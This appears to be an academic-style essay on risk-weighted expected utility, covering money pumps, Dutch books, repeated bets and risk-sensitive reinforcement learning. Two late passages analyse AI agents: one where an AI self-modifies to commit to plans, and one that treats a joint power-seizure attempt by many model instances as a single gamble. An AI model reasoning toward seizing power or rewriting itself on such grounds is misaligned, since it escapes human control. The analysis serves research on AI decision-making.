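Even a very risk-avoidant donor has a better option than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that she could work directly against possible causes of a miserable long future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, it is better to replace a chance of misery with an equal chance of a middling or happy future than with an equal chance of extinction.

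Pettigrew's figures show that extinction is a poor way to reduce the risk of a long miserable future. The Quiet End Foundation makes extinction more likely by 1 in 100,000 but makes the miserable future less likely by only about one in a trillion. With r(p) = p², the donation is worth 18 million units. A charity that shifted the same one-in-a-trillion chance from the miserable future to the middling one would add 20 million, so it would be the better choice even if it reduced the risk of misery by only slightly more than nine tenths as much.

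Threats to a good future may be hard to remove permanently, since a tyranny that falls can return. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that hastening extinction would probably also make misery more likely. A peaceful end would require everyone to stop having children, which nobody expects, and more violent means could leave survivors in a much worse world. In Pettigrew's model, if a campaign for extinction accidentally raised the chance of a long miserable future by one in a trillion, that increase would cancel the campaign's whole benefit.

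Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do find one way a risk function weakens the case for delaying extinction. In their example, civilizations on Earth and a nearby planet have a 0.7 probability of both becoming utopias and a 0.3 probability of both becoming dystopias. A utopia has a utility of 100, a dystopia −100 and a lifeless planet 0. With r(p) = p², letting both civilizations continue is worth −4, so the agent would prefer both planets to be lifeless.

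She can end life on Earth now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting humanity end life on both planets. If the technology fails, she will end life on Earth anyway. Ending life on Earth now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting might allow her to prevent a gamble that she considers too risky. Waiting adds a 50% chance of a middling outcome, in which both planets are lifeless. This lowers the weight of a utopia on the other planet from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight of a dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

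## A choice made in stages

In most of the cases so far, the agent chooses once, but many decisions come in stages, with news arriving in between. Under risk-weighted expected utility, the weight of an outcome depends on the other possible outcomes. News that rules out some possibilities can therefore reverse an agent's preference, even if her utilities and her attitude to risk stay the same.

One can show this by splitting the first Allais choice into two stages. The lottery has 100 tickets, as before. If one of tickets 1 to 89 is drawn, the agent gets $1 million and has nothing to decide. If one of the other eleven is drawn, she learns only that it is one of those eleven, and then chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

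### How the preference reverses

Before the draw, she can plan to take the sure million, which gives her gamble A, or plan to take the risk, which gives her gamble B. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But if one of the last eleven tickets comes up, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million. She then drops her plan and takes the risk, a reversal that decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency.

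Before the draw, taking the million removes a 1% chance of ending up with nothing, which has a weight of 0.0199, and gives up a 10% chance of one extra unit, which has a weight of 0.01. After the draw, these weights are about 0.17 and 0.83. The 89 safe tickets, which had increased the relative weight of the chance of nothing, are now gone. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities prefers the risk both before and after the draw, because the safe tickets pay the same under either plan and so don't affect the comparison.

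The reversal doesn't depend on setting u($5m) at 2. After the draw, she prefers the risk if u($5m) is above 1.21, which is also the condition for preferring C to D in the original problem. With r(p) = p², anyone who has the Allais preferences will therefore change her mind in the staged version.

Remote threats can have the same effect. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mugger is serious. If he is, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 750 units unless the agent pays him 1 unit. Before she knows whether he is serious, planning to refuse has an REU of −0.0015, and planning to pay a serious mugger has an REU of −0.0020, so she plans to refuse. If she then learns that he is serious, refusing has an REU of about −1.5 and paying has an REU of −1, so she pays.

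At first, both the fee and the harm were remote losses, and each counted for about twice its probability. If the mugger turns out to be serious, the fee becomes certain and counts at its actual size, while the harm is still remote and counts for about twice its probability. An expected utility maximizer would refuse at both stages. With r(p) = p², splitting a promise in the same way causes no reversal if the alternative to the prize is nothing, because the weight of two successive chances is the product of their separate weights.

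### Paying for fewer options and less information

An agent who foresees her change of mind in the lottery knows that she will end up with B unless she binds herself to taking the million. She would give up as much as 1 − 0.9901 = 0.0099 units of utility to do so, which is $9,900 if her utility rises evenly over the first million dollars. Yet she could get the million without paying anything by choosing it when the time came.

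She would pay the same amount to avoid free information. Suppose that before she chooses between A and B, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is one of the last eleven. If she listens, she will end up with B, whereas otherwise she would choose A. An expected utility maximizer has no such reason to avoid information, because he changes his plan only when the change also raises his expected utility as he judged it before learning anything new.

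Buchak explains that true information can lead a person to do worse. Suppose ticket 100 has been drawn, and the agent learns only that the ticket is one of the last eleven. Her confidence in winning $5 million rises from 10% to 91%, so she takes the risk and gets nothing. Before she learns anything, she thinks the information is not worth that danger.

### Three policies

An agent can deal with her future choices in three ways. A naive agent makes the plan she likes best but decides afresh at each stage. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and takes them as given. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it. Suppose that before the draw, someone offers, for a fee of 0.005, to bind the agent to taking the million.

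| Policy | What she does | What she gets | REU before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sees no need to pay, then takes the risk if it arises | Gamble B | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Pays to be bound | $1m less the fee | 0.995 |
| Resolute | Doesn't pay, and takes the million | $1m | 1 |

A different scheme exploits the naive agent. Suppose she starts with B. An exploiter charges her 0.005 to exchange it for A, and if one of the last eleven tickets comes up, he charges her again to change back. Whichever ticket is drawn, she is worse off than if she had kept B. A sophisticated agent would refuse the first exchange because she can foresee the second. As Briggs points out, the two schemes rely on incompatible assumptions about how the agent chooses, and neither works on a resolute agent. Buchak rejects naive choice and thinks that an REU maximizer can be either sophisticated or resolute.

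### Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who is offered three jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes he has his first contract again and is $60 poorer.

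An REU maximizer is immune to this pump. Each gamble has a single value for her, so her preferences can't go in a circle.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Someone who judges bets one at a time can also turn down a guaranteed gain. In Joyce's example, Jacob's utility is linear in money and his risk function is r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him, for 10¢, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Another offers to buy the same bet from him for 50¢. Considered alone, the bet is worth only 9¢ to Jacob, so he refuses the first offer. He also refuses the second, because he would need at least 51¢ to accept a 30% chance of having to pay out $1. Accepting both offers would have earned him 40¢ whether or not the event occurred.

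Buchak replies that Jacob refuses only if he is myopic, treating each offer as the only one he will get. If he knows about both offers, he can compare four plans. Accepting either one alone is worth −1¢, accepting neither is worth nothing, and accepting both is worth 40¢. He buys the first bet as a step toward selling it, and once he holds it he has no reason to change his mind.

Joyce also considered whether Jacob could refuse the first bet and then lower his price for the second. Buchak agrees that this would be unreasonable, since refusing a bet leaves his assets unchanged. Buying the first bet does change them, which matters because a bet that would be risky for someone with a sure income can cancel a risk for someone who already holds the opposite bet.

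When Jacob is unsure whether the second offer will come, he should buy the first bet if he gives that offer a chance of more than about 7%, with these numbers. Below that, he may miss out on free money, but Buchak doesn't think this makes him irrational. He never sees a way to get the money and rejects it.

The same reply works for risk-inclined agents. With r(p) = √p, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads is worth about 71¢ to the agent, and so is a bet on tails. An agent who bought both bets at 70¢ each would spend $1.40 to receive exactly $1. One who considers the bets together can see this and will refuse to buy both.

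### A pump that works on agents with foresight

Foresight doesn't protect an REU maximizer in the staged lottery, since she pays to be bound because she foresees what she would otherwise choose. Gustafsson's money pump for preferences that violate independence (an axiom much like the sure-thing principle) has the same structure. He requires the agent to know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality.

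Another of his pumps starts from the Allais preferences. We can illustrate it with r(p) = p². Suppose a coin toss will give the agent gamble D on heads and gamble B on tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to exchange D for C, or B for A, for a fee of 0.006. She would accept either exchange, because C is worth 0.0079 more to her than D, and A is worth 0.0099 more than B.

But an even chance of C or A is the same gamble as an even chance of D or B. Both give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Her future exchanges will therefore cost her 0.006 and gain her nothing overall. If she foresees this, she will pay the exploiter 0.003 to go away before the toss. She then has her original gamble minus the fee, though she could have kept the gamble for free by refusing every offer.

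This pump assumes that she chooses by backward induction, predicting her last choice first and working back to the present. It also assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. An REU maximizer already accepts the remaining assumptions, such as a weak form of stochastic dominance.

### Whether the better plan is available

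Buchak answers that a sophisticated agent who pays to be bound does as well as she can. She would do better by declining to pay and then taking the million, but she knows she wouldn't take it, so that plan isn't available to her. Buchak also doesn't think the agent should defer to her later self. The earlier and later preferences are each appropriate at their own time, and "there is no fact of the matter about which perspective is better".

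In a review of Buchak's book, Arif Ahmed objects that knowing you won't do something is different from being unable to do it. He thinks an act is available, in the sense that matters, when you would do it if you wanted to. He compares the agent to Charlie, who would like to have exactly one glass of wine but knows that after one he will want a second, so his best course may be to drink nothing. Ahmed argues that Charlie could always have avoided the second glass, and that risk-weighting leaves the agent worse off in the same way that weakness of will does Charlie.

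He also thinks the agent's view of the information is incoherent. Before the draw, she considers it a bad basis for choosing. Once she has it, she considers it a good one, or finds that it makes no difference if one of the first 89 tickets came up. She can predict all this before she learns anything.

Ahmed's argument relies on event-wise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good whichever of several events occurs and better in at least one of them. Taking the risk is better for the agent if one of the last eleven tickets comes up and makes no difference otherwise, so by this principle she should plan to take it. Buchak accepts the principle only when each event is a fully specified state, in this case a single ticket. A is better on ticket 100 and B is better on tickets 90 to 99, so neither dominates the other when they are compared ticket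 by ticket.

Gustafsson grants that the agent can't make her later self follow the better plan. But he says his argument criticizes her preferences, not her first choice, and her preferences are what prevent her from following that plan. This is a good answer to Buchak. Most people would pay to bind themselves against a future craving, but they would usually regard the craving as the problem. The risk-avoidant agent develops nothing like a craving and only learns which tickets have been ruled out.

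Gustafsson considers several versions of resoluteness, the policy of sticking to an earlier plan, and rejects them all. He thinks it is irrational for her to stick to the plan if that means acting against what she now prefers, all things considered. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she has conceded that the old ones needed changing. If she becomes unable to depart from the plan, she has gained an option that the original problem didn't include, and an exploiter could make that option expensive. She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but he thinks a past decision gives her no reason to do so once the grounds for that decision are gone.

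An REU maximizer who already rejects the sure-thing principle may also want to reject separability. But the sure-thing principle requires her to ignore shared outcomes that may still occur, while separability requires her to ignore outcomes that no longer can. Before the draw, the 89 safe tickets help determine how risky B is, but it is harder to explain why they should matter after she learns that none of them came up. A resolute agent needs such an explanation, and a sophisticated one has to accept that she will sometimes pay for nothing. This is a real drawback of the theory, even if the loss is less than 1% of the value of the million.

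### Will capable AI agents come to maximize expected utility?

Some AI researchers have used these arguments to predict how AI systems will behave. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that any AI system able to improve itself will come to behave like an expected utility maximizer, whatever its original design. Such a system tries to remove its "vulnerabilities", which are tendencies that waste its resources by its own standards, such as having circular preferences or accepting bets that lose whatever happens. He argued that a system with no vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility.

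Omohundro thought the argument applied better to AI than to animals. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution had not corrected this mistake because it removes only weaknesses that animals' surroundings expose. A self-improving system could look for weaknesses in itself that nobody has exploited yet.

It is unclear whether an REU maximizer's weakness counts as exploitation. *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) defines exploitation as a system giving up resources and getting nothing it values in return. A sophisticated agent that pays 0.005 to be bound gets something it values, because it avoids gamble B. The fee is wasted only compared with a plan that the agent knows it won't follow, and Buchak and Ahmed disagree on this point.

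Even if the system wants to remove the weakness, it would choose to commit to its plan rather than maximize expected utility. Suppose an AI agent with r(p) = p² can rewrite its own program before the draw. If it turns itself into an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities, it will take the risk, which it now values at 0.9901. If it programs itself to keep to its plan, it gets the million, which it values at 1. It therefore prefers to commit, and it would still have the Allais preferences afterwards. Gustafsson could reply that needing to commit shows that something was wrong with the agent's preferences. That may be so, but Omohundro's prediction is about what such agents will become, and this one would not become an expected utility maximizer.

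Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects more generally that the theorems people cite in this debate, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are representation theorems like Buchak's. They don't prove that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything. Only money-pump arguments support that claim, and they need assumptions that may be false. Thornley's own example concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. An REU maximizer satisfies that axiom, but his point applies equally to separability. Expected utility theory and REU theory both have representation theorems, so such a theorem alone can't favor one over the other.

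Practical considerations also make full convergence on expected utility doubtful. An exploitable preference does no harm until someone discovers it and can take advantage of it. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against fraud, threats or better-informed traders, and a developer might do more good by working on those problems. Majority voting can give a company's board circular preferences, yet companies run by such boards survive in competitive markets. Exact maximization can also require an impractical amount of computation. These considerations are compatible with some pressure toward expected utility, especially where exploitation is common and easy.

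Recent evidence on language models gives Omohundro's prediction some support. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that later generations of models depart less from rational choice than earlier ones, and Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Neither finding shows that a need to avoid exploitation caused the trend. A model could also pass tests of transitivity and still have a convex risk function, which would show up only in choices like Allais's.

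Developers could apply this pressure deliberately. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against Dutch books of limited complexity, and predicts that the resulting coherence will extend to new cases of the same complexity but not to more complex ones. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a bookmaker could win from a model whose current predictions differ from the average of the predictions it expects to make after learning more. If D is the distance between the current predictions and that average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, or about 9% when D is 0.1.

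Both proposals concern beliefs, however, and an REU maximizer's beliefs can be coherent. In the staged lottery, the agent's probabilities before and after the draw are consistent, so D is 0. Training that removed every such inconsistency would leave the agent's risk function unchanged.

Some researchers would prefer AI agents to violate the axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for agents that can leave some options unranked and can treat some differences in value as infinitely larger than others. It criticizes the usual method of collecting data on human preferences, which forces people to choose between two options even when they find them incomparable. Infinite differences in value violate continuity, the one axiom of expected utility for which Gustafsson found no true money pump. An agent with such values might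 pay a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk, but this is not a guaranteed loss, because the risk is real and the fee removes it.

Satisfying all the axioms wouldn't make an AI agent sensible about extreme payoffs either. Money-pump arguments constrain how an agent combines utilities and probabilities, but they don't require its utility to have a ceiling. If the agent described above had no ceiling on its utility, it would take a prize of more than a trillion units to make it give up a sure 1 unit for a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If it also gave up its risk function, a prize of just over a million units would be enough.

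## A good bet offered many times

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused the single bet as too risky but said he would accept a series of a hundred. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses these answers to ask whether risk-weighted expected utility differs much from expected utility in practice.

If $100 is one unit of utility, the bet is an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2. With r(p) = p², a single play is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the agent refuses it. A package of two plays, which can end in −2, 1 or 4, is still worth less than 0, but she accepts a package of three.

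| Plays | EU | REU | REU per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.36 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 41.5 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 473 | 0.47 |

REU here equals expected utility minus half the expected gap between the totals of two independent runs of the whole series. Expected utility grows in proportion to the number of plays, while the gap grows only with the square root of that number, because wins and losses partly cancel out. For this bet, half the gap is about 0.85 times the square root of the number of plays, or about 8.5 for a hundred plays. Buchak proved in her book that the REU per play of any repeated gamble approaches the gamble's expected utility as the number of plays grows.

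The result depends on the bets being independent. If one coin toss settled all hundred, the agent would lose 100 or win 200, and the package would be worth −25.

Samuelson showed in 1963 that if an expected utility maximizer would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, he must also refuse the series. Whatever he has won or lost by then, the hundredth bet lowers his expected utility, so he prefers ninety-nine bets to a hundred. For the same reason he prefers ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none. REU allows both of the colleague's answers, which looks like a point in its favor.

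### Looking ahead

Thoma objects that people rarely face just one such bet. Every working day, for example, a commuter may choose between cycling, which always gets her to work on time, and taking the train, which may make her late or leave her time for a coffee. If the utilities match those of Samuelson's bet and her risk function is r(p) = p², she will cycle on both days when she plans two days at a time, but take the train on all three when she plans three days at a time. Adding an unrelated gamble, such as lunch at an unreliable restaurant, can change her choice in the same way.

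Thoma assumes that a rational agent tries to choose as she would if she considered all her life's decisions together, and that the agent is resolute, meaning she keeps to her best overall plan. With enough independent bets ahead of her, such an agent treats each small one almost exactly as an expected utility maximizer would. Her risk function then has almost no effect on her everyday choices, including the refusals of small bets that it was supposed to explain.

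A defender of REU can reject resoluteness, but that also has an unwelcome result. Suppose the agent predicts her own later choices and learns each result before the next offer. When the hundredth bet comes, nothing else is uncertain, so she refuses it. Knowing this, she treats the ninety-ninth as the last and refuses that too, and the same reasoning leads her to refuse every earlier bet. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they leave her with nothing, even though she would pay up to 41.5 units to be bound to accept all hundred.

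This reasoning works only if the agent knows which bet is last and learns the results promptly. If the results stay secret until the end, an agent who already holds one unresolved bet gains 0.125 by adding a second, and she will accept all hundred. Thoma also points out that the backward reasoning can fail when the agent doesn't know which bet will be last. Suppose there is an even chance of another bet after each one. If the agent expects to accept the later bets, accepting the present one adds about 0.08. But if she expects to refuse them, she will refuse this one too, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

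The defender can also reject the other assumption and say that rationality doesn't settle how far ahead to plan. Thoma replies that the same risk function could then lead an agent to accept every bet, refuse every bet or accept some of them, depending on how she groups them. The function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk, and it would give her little guidance. This is a serious problem for REU as a guide to everyday choices, such as how to commute or what to have for lunch, but it matters less for decisions too large to group with others.

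### The same choice in many hands

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* extends the argument to decisions about other people. An avalanche has trapped ten hikers. One rescue plan has an even chance of saving all ten or nobody, and another is certain to save four. With r(p) = p², the risky plan is worth 2.5 lives to the agent, so she prefers the safe one. If she were choosing one plan to use in eight or more independent avalanches, she would prefer the risky one.

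Few people direct eight avalanche rescues, but Zhao answers that the decisions need not be alike, as long as there are many of them, the risks are independent and no single decision's stakes far outweigh the rest. The decisions also need not be made by one person. Zhao suggests that each of us should follow the rule we would most like everyone to follow, which for nearly everyone is to maximize expected moral value.

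A rescuer might object that she controls only her own choice and prefers the safe plan whatever other rescuers do. Zhao replies that the rescuer would be making an exception for herself without any special reason. That reply will persuade people who already think morality consists of rules for everyone. But a risk-avoidant agent who judges her act by its own prospects can reject the reply without inconsistency.

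Zhao concedes that the argument from a single life does not cover people near the end of their lives, who have few decisions left. An old and a young official could face the same epidemic with the same attitude to risk, but the argument would give only the young one a reason to gamble.

### How many plays are enough

Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that for any continuous risk function, the option with the higher expected value has the higher REU if the agent repeats the choice often enough, or if enough other risky choices follow it. The result therefore matters only to an agent who faces enough such choices in her lifetime. Most expected utility maximizers with concave utility functions also come to prefer the option with the higher expected value, though those with constant absolute risk aversion never do. But if two options have equal expected value, a risk-avoidant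 agent keeps preferring the safer one however often she repeats the choice.

The required number can be enormous. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can pay for surgery that cures one person of blindness, or for lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101. The lobbying is better on average by only 0.01 of a cure. With r(p) = p², the donor would have to make this choice about 321,000 times before she preferred to lobby every time, which is once a day for nearly 900 years. (Wilkinson gives the number as 11, which is a miscalculation. The correct figure makes his point stronger.)

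Wilkinson also argues that a more cautious risk function can justify refusing bets even when they come in long series, and that the caution required is not really extreme. But it is extreme for Samuelson's bet. With a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ, refusing the package of a hundred requires an exponent above 1,000, and an agent that cautious would not risk 1 unit for a 99% chance of winning 20,000. Rabin's theorem raises a similar difficulty for expected utility theory.

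His point about high stakes is more convincing. Suppose the agent has 10,000 more plays of Samuelson's bet ahead of her, and their total has a standard deviation of 150. With r(p) = p², she will also accept a bet that loses 100 or wins 200, but still refuse one that loses 200 or wins 400. To accept a bet that loses a billion or wins two billion, she would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ of the small bets ahead of her. Thoma limits her conclusion to small stakes, and Wilkinson answers that a theory can be a real alternative even if it differs only in the decisions that matter most.

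### Rare prizes and final losses

A risk-avoidant agent will accept a bet with a rare prize only as part of a long series, even when the bet is very favorable. Suppose each play costs 1 unit and gives a one-in-a-million chance of a prize. The table shows roughly how many plays an agent with r(p) = p² needs before she wants the package.

| Prize | Expected winnings per play | Plays needed |
|---|---|---|
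| 2 million | 2 | 1.1 million |
| 10 million | 10 | 111,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 |

With a prize of 2 million, a thousand plays cost 1,000 units, but the winnings have an REU of only about 2. She wants the package only when it offers about a two-thirds chance of at least one win. The larger prizes need fewer plays because their size makes up for their improbability, as it did with the mugger's promises; repetition contributes little.

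A loss that ends the series is worse still. A bet that gains 1 unit with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 50 has an expected utility of 0.49, but with r(p) = p² its risk-weighted expected utility is about −0.015. An agent with this risk function will accept a package of five such bets if she can continue after a loss.

If the loss is death, the agent rejects the series however many plays it offers. She values it as the worse of two independent runs, which is the run where death comes first. Each play that she reaches in both runs therefore adds −0.015, the same as a single play. A series of up to 100 plays is worth about −0.65 to her, although its expected utility is 31. Later wins can't make up for a loss that prevents them, so repeating a gamble with a person's life, or with the survival of humanity, doesn't make it acceptable to her.

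### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Uncertainty about things the agent can't affect can also make a bet more attractive, because those things contribute to the total value of what happens. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that with enough of this background uncertainty, many gambles with a higher expected value stochastically dominate their alternatives, even though they don't when considered alone. Every theory that respects stochastic dominance must then recommend them, including REU with any strictly increasing risk function.

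Samuelson's bet, which offers equal chances of gaining 2 and losing 1, shows how this works. For any level of total utility, winning lifts the total to at least that level if the background alone would have fallen short by up to 2. Losing drops the total below that level if the background alone would have reached it with less than 1 to spare. So the bet dominates refusal if, at every level, the first case is at least as probable as the second. The first case covers a range twice as wide, so this holds when the background is spread out enough and its probabilities don't fall too steeply toward the bottom.

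A standard deviation of about 2.9 is enough for the bet to dominate if the background has double-exponential tails, where each further unit from the center reduces the probability by the same proportion. Under a bell curve, the probabilities fall ever more steeply, and at very low levels the narrow successes always outnumber the near misses, so the bet never strictly dominates. An agent with r(p) = p² still accepts it once the standard deviation passes about 0.9, because those levels are so improbable. Similarly, Thoma and Weisberg's reversal of the Allais preferences came from uncertainty about the rest of the chooser's life.

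The amount of background uncertainty needed for dominance depends on the stakes. With a double-exponential background, giving up 1 unit for a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million dominates refusing only if the background's standard deviation is at least 1.8 million. Tarsney regards this as an advantage, since dominance supports expected utility in ordinary cases without requiring anyone to give in to Pascal's mugger. An REU maximizer with unbounded utility still gives in to a large enough promise, whether or not giving in dominates refusing.

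According to *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, people who want to do as much good as possible are probably extremely unsure how much moral value the universe contains. Given this background uncertainty, a risk-avoidant donor who cares about the whole world should often be less cautious than her risk function suggests. This conclusion doesn't apply if she cares only about the difference her own gift makes, because the background is then irrelevant. Human extinction may also be an exception. Unless most of the uncertainty is about value beyond humanity, the possible loss is about as large as the background itself, so there is little other uncertainty to reduce the need for caution.

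### Many copies of one agent

A single choice can also amount to many if other agents are making it at the same time. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat her choice as evidence about the world, including what people like her will choose. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that anyone who accepts this theory must in practice be risk-neutral about moral decisions.

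His example is a choice between saving one person from drowning for certain and taking a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth about 0.03 lives. But if the agent gambles, she learns that others who reason as she does are probably gambling too, elsewhere in the universe. Since distant lives matter morally as much as near ones, she should evaluate all these gambles together. If the others' choices matched hers perfectly and the outcomes of their gambles were independent, about 16,500 decision-makers would be enough to make her gamble.

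Some risk functions would require more decision-makers than any finite universe contains. Wilkinson therefore relies on cosmological theories that imply there are infinitely many. With infinitely many independent gambles, the policy with the higher expected value turns out better with probability 1, if policies are compared by their total value within ever larger regions of space and time. He argues that this still holds if a minority of agents tend to choose the opposite, and if nearby agents' outcomes are correlated, as long as the correlation fades with distance.

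Causal decision theorists can ignore this, because the agent's choice has no effect on those distant strangers. It also doesn't matter for self-interested choices, since strangers' winnings don't benefit the agent.

AI models are a more familiar case, because a developer can run thousands of instances of one model at once. The instances are likely to choose alike, and their existence doesn't depend on any claim about cosmology. Whether their gambles form a package depends partly on what they want. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to be cautious about resources, considers two kinds of instance: those that care as much about payments to other instances as about their own, and those that care only about their own. Suppose a thousand instances with r(p) = p² are each offered Samuelson's bet on a separate coin. If they care about the total and treat their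 choice as a shared policy, accepting is worth 473. If each cares only about its own payoff, the bet is worth −0.25 to each, so they all refuse.

The outcomes of bets taken by instances of one model may also be correlated, since a flaw in one instance is usually a flaw in all. Suppose there is some chance that a single coin flip decides every bet, and that otherwise each bet has its own independent flip. With r(p) = p², once that chance exceeds about 42%, no number of instances makes the package acceptable. A joint attempt to seize power is the extreme case, because it succeeds or fails for every instance together and so is a single bet however many take part.

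## A learning agent that weights its returns by rank

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement, which means they act, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behavior to earn more. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, such as one game, often with later rewards counting slightly less. A standard agent maximizes its expected return. It therefore maximizes expected utility, with reward as the utility, and is indifferent between a sure 50 points and an even chance of 100 points or nothing.

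*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) connects this objective to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a designer can represent those preferences with rewards by making each reward equal to the change in utility from the latest step. An REU maximizer violates the independence axiom, so no choice of rewards will make a standard agent behave like one. The designer has to change how the agent uses its returns.

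### From a spread of returns to a choice

A standard agent learns one number for each action, the average return, and a risk function needs more than that. Distributional reinforcement learning supplies the rest, because the agent learns how likely each return is. It can then choose an action as follows:

1. Sample some returns for the action.
2. Sort them from worst to best.
3. Weight each one by r(chance of a return at least this good) minus r(chance of a better one).
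4. Multiply each return by its weight and add up the results.
5. Do the same for every other action, and take the action with the highest total.

Suppose the agent samples five returns for one action, so that each has a probability of 0.2.

| Return | Chance of at least this return | Weight with r(p) = p² | Return × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 0.36 | −3.60 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
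| 3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The total is −2.04, although the average return is 3. If another action yields 1 for certain, the standard agent turns it down and the risk-avoidant agent takes it. Buchak's step formula gives the same value: −10 + 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.04 × 17 = −2.04.

Engineers call this kind of total a distortion risk measure. They usually apply their function to the chance of doing no better than a given return, so Buchak's convex function r(p) = p² becomes the concave function h(q) = 1 − (1 − q)². *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with a continuous spread of returns, the weight at each point is the slope of the risk function. This measure has the same form as REU, except that the weights apply directly to returns, so the agent is like Bob, whose caution comes entirely from his risk function.

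Some training methods use a risk function implicitly. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scoring a group of attempts by its best member estimates a distortion risk measure. With N attempts, the risk function is r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is risk-inclined. If N is 4, a one-in-a-million jackpot is weighted as if its probability were about four in a million, and a one-in-a-million disaster gets almost no weight.

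### Cautious agents in Atari games

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method of this kind. Its neural network takes the game screen and a number between 0 and 1, and estimates the return at that point in the ranking. For 0.1, it estimates the return that a tenth of outcomes fall below. Drawing these numbers more often from the low end makes the agent cautious. One of the formulas the paper proposes for this, with its parameter set to −1, gives r(p) = p².

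The experiments compared average scores on six Atari games under several risk functions. In Asterix and Assault, the cautious agents scored much higher than the risk-neutral one. The most cautious agent scored somewhat lower in Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the risk-neutral one in three games.

Caution raised the average score even though the risk-neutral agent was the one trying to maximize it, so the risk-neutral agent must not have found the best way to play. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may have helped the agents stay alive longer, which earns more points in many games. These scores are evidence that a risk function can help an agent learn, but they don't show an agent accepting a lower average to avoid bad outcomes.

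Dabney and colleagues also describe curving the utility function and reweighting the probabilities as fundamentally equivalent, because the two functions are inverses of each other. The equivalence holds for gambles between nothing and a single prize, but it fails once the lowest payoff rises above zero, as with Alice and Bob.

### Ignoring the best outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the most widely studied measure in this field, is the average of a given worst fraction of outcomes. For the five returns above, the CVaR of the worst 40% is the average of −10 and 0, which is −5. The corresponding risk function is 0 for every probability up to 0.6 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Changing the best return from 20 to 2,000 would leave the CVaR at −5 but raise the REU with r(p) = p² to about 77.

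An agent that maximizes the CVaR of the worst 20% therefore ignores the mugger's promises unless their chance of coming true is above 80%. It also violates the strict part of stochastic dominance, for the same reason as the agent who ignores small chances. Threats affect it more than they affect most agents, because it weights an unlikely loss at five times its probability.

An agent trained on CVaR learns only from its worst episodes and nothing from its best ones, a problem engineers call blindness to success. The usual remedy is to mix CVaR with the average return. This makes the agent easier to train, but it also makes it vulnerable to the mugger again. If CVaR and the average each get half the weight, the agent will give up a sure 1 unit for a one-in-a-million chance of more than 2 million, whereas an agent with r(p) = p² would require more than a trillion.

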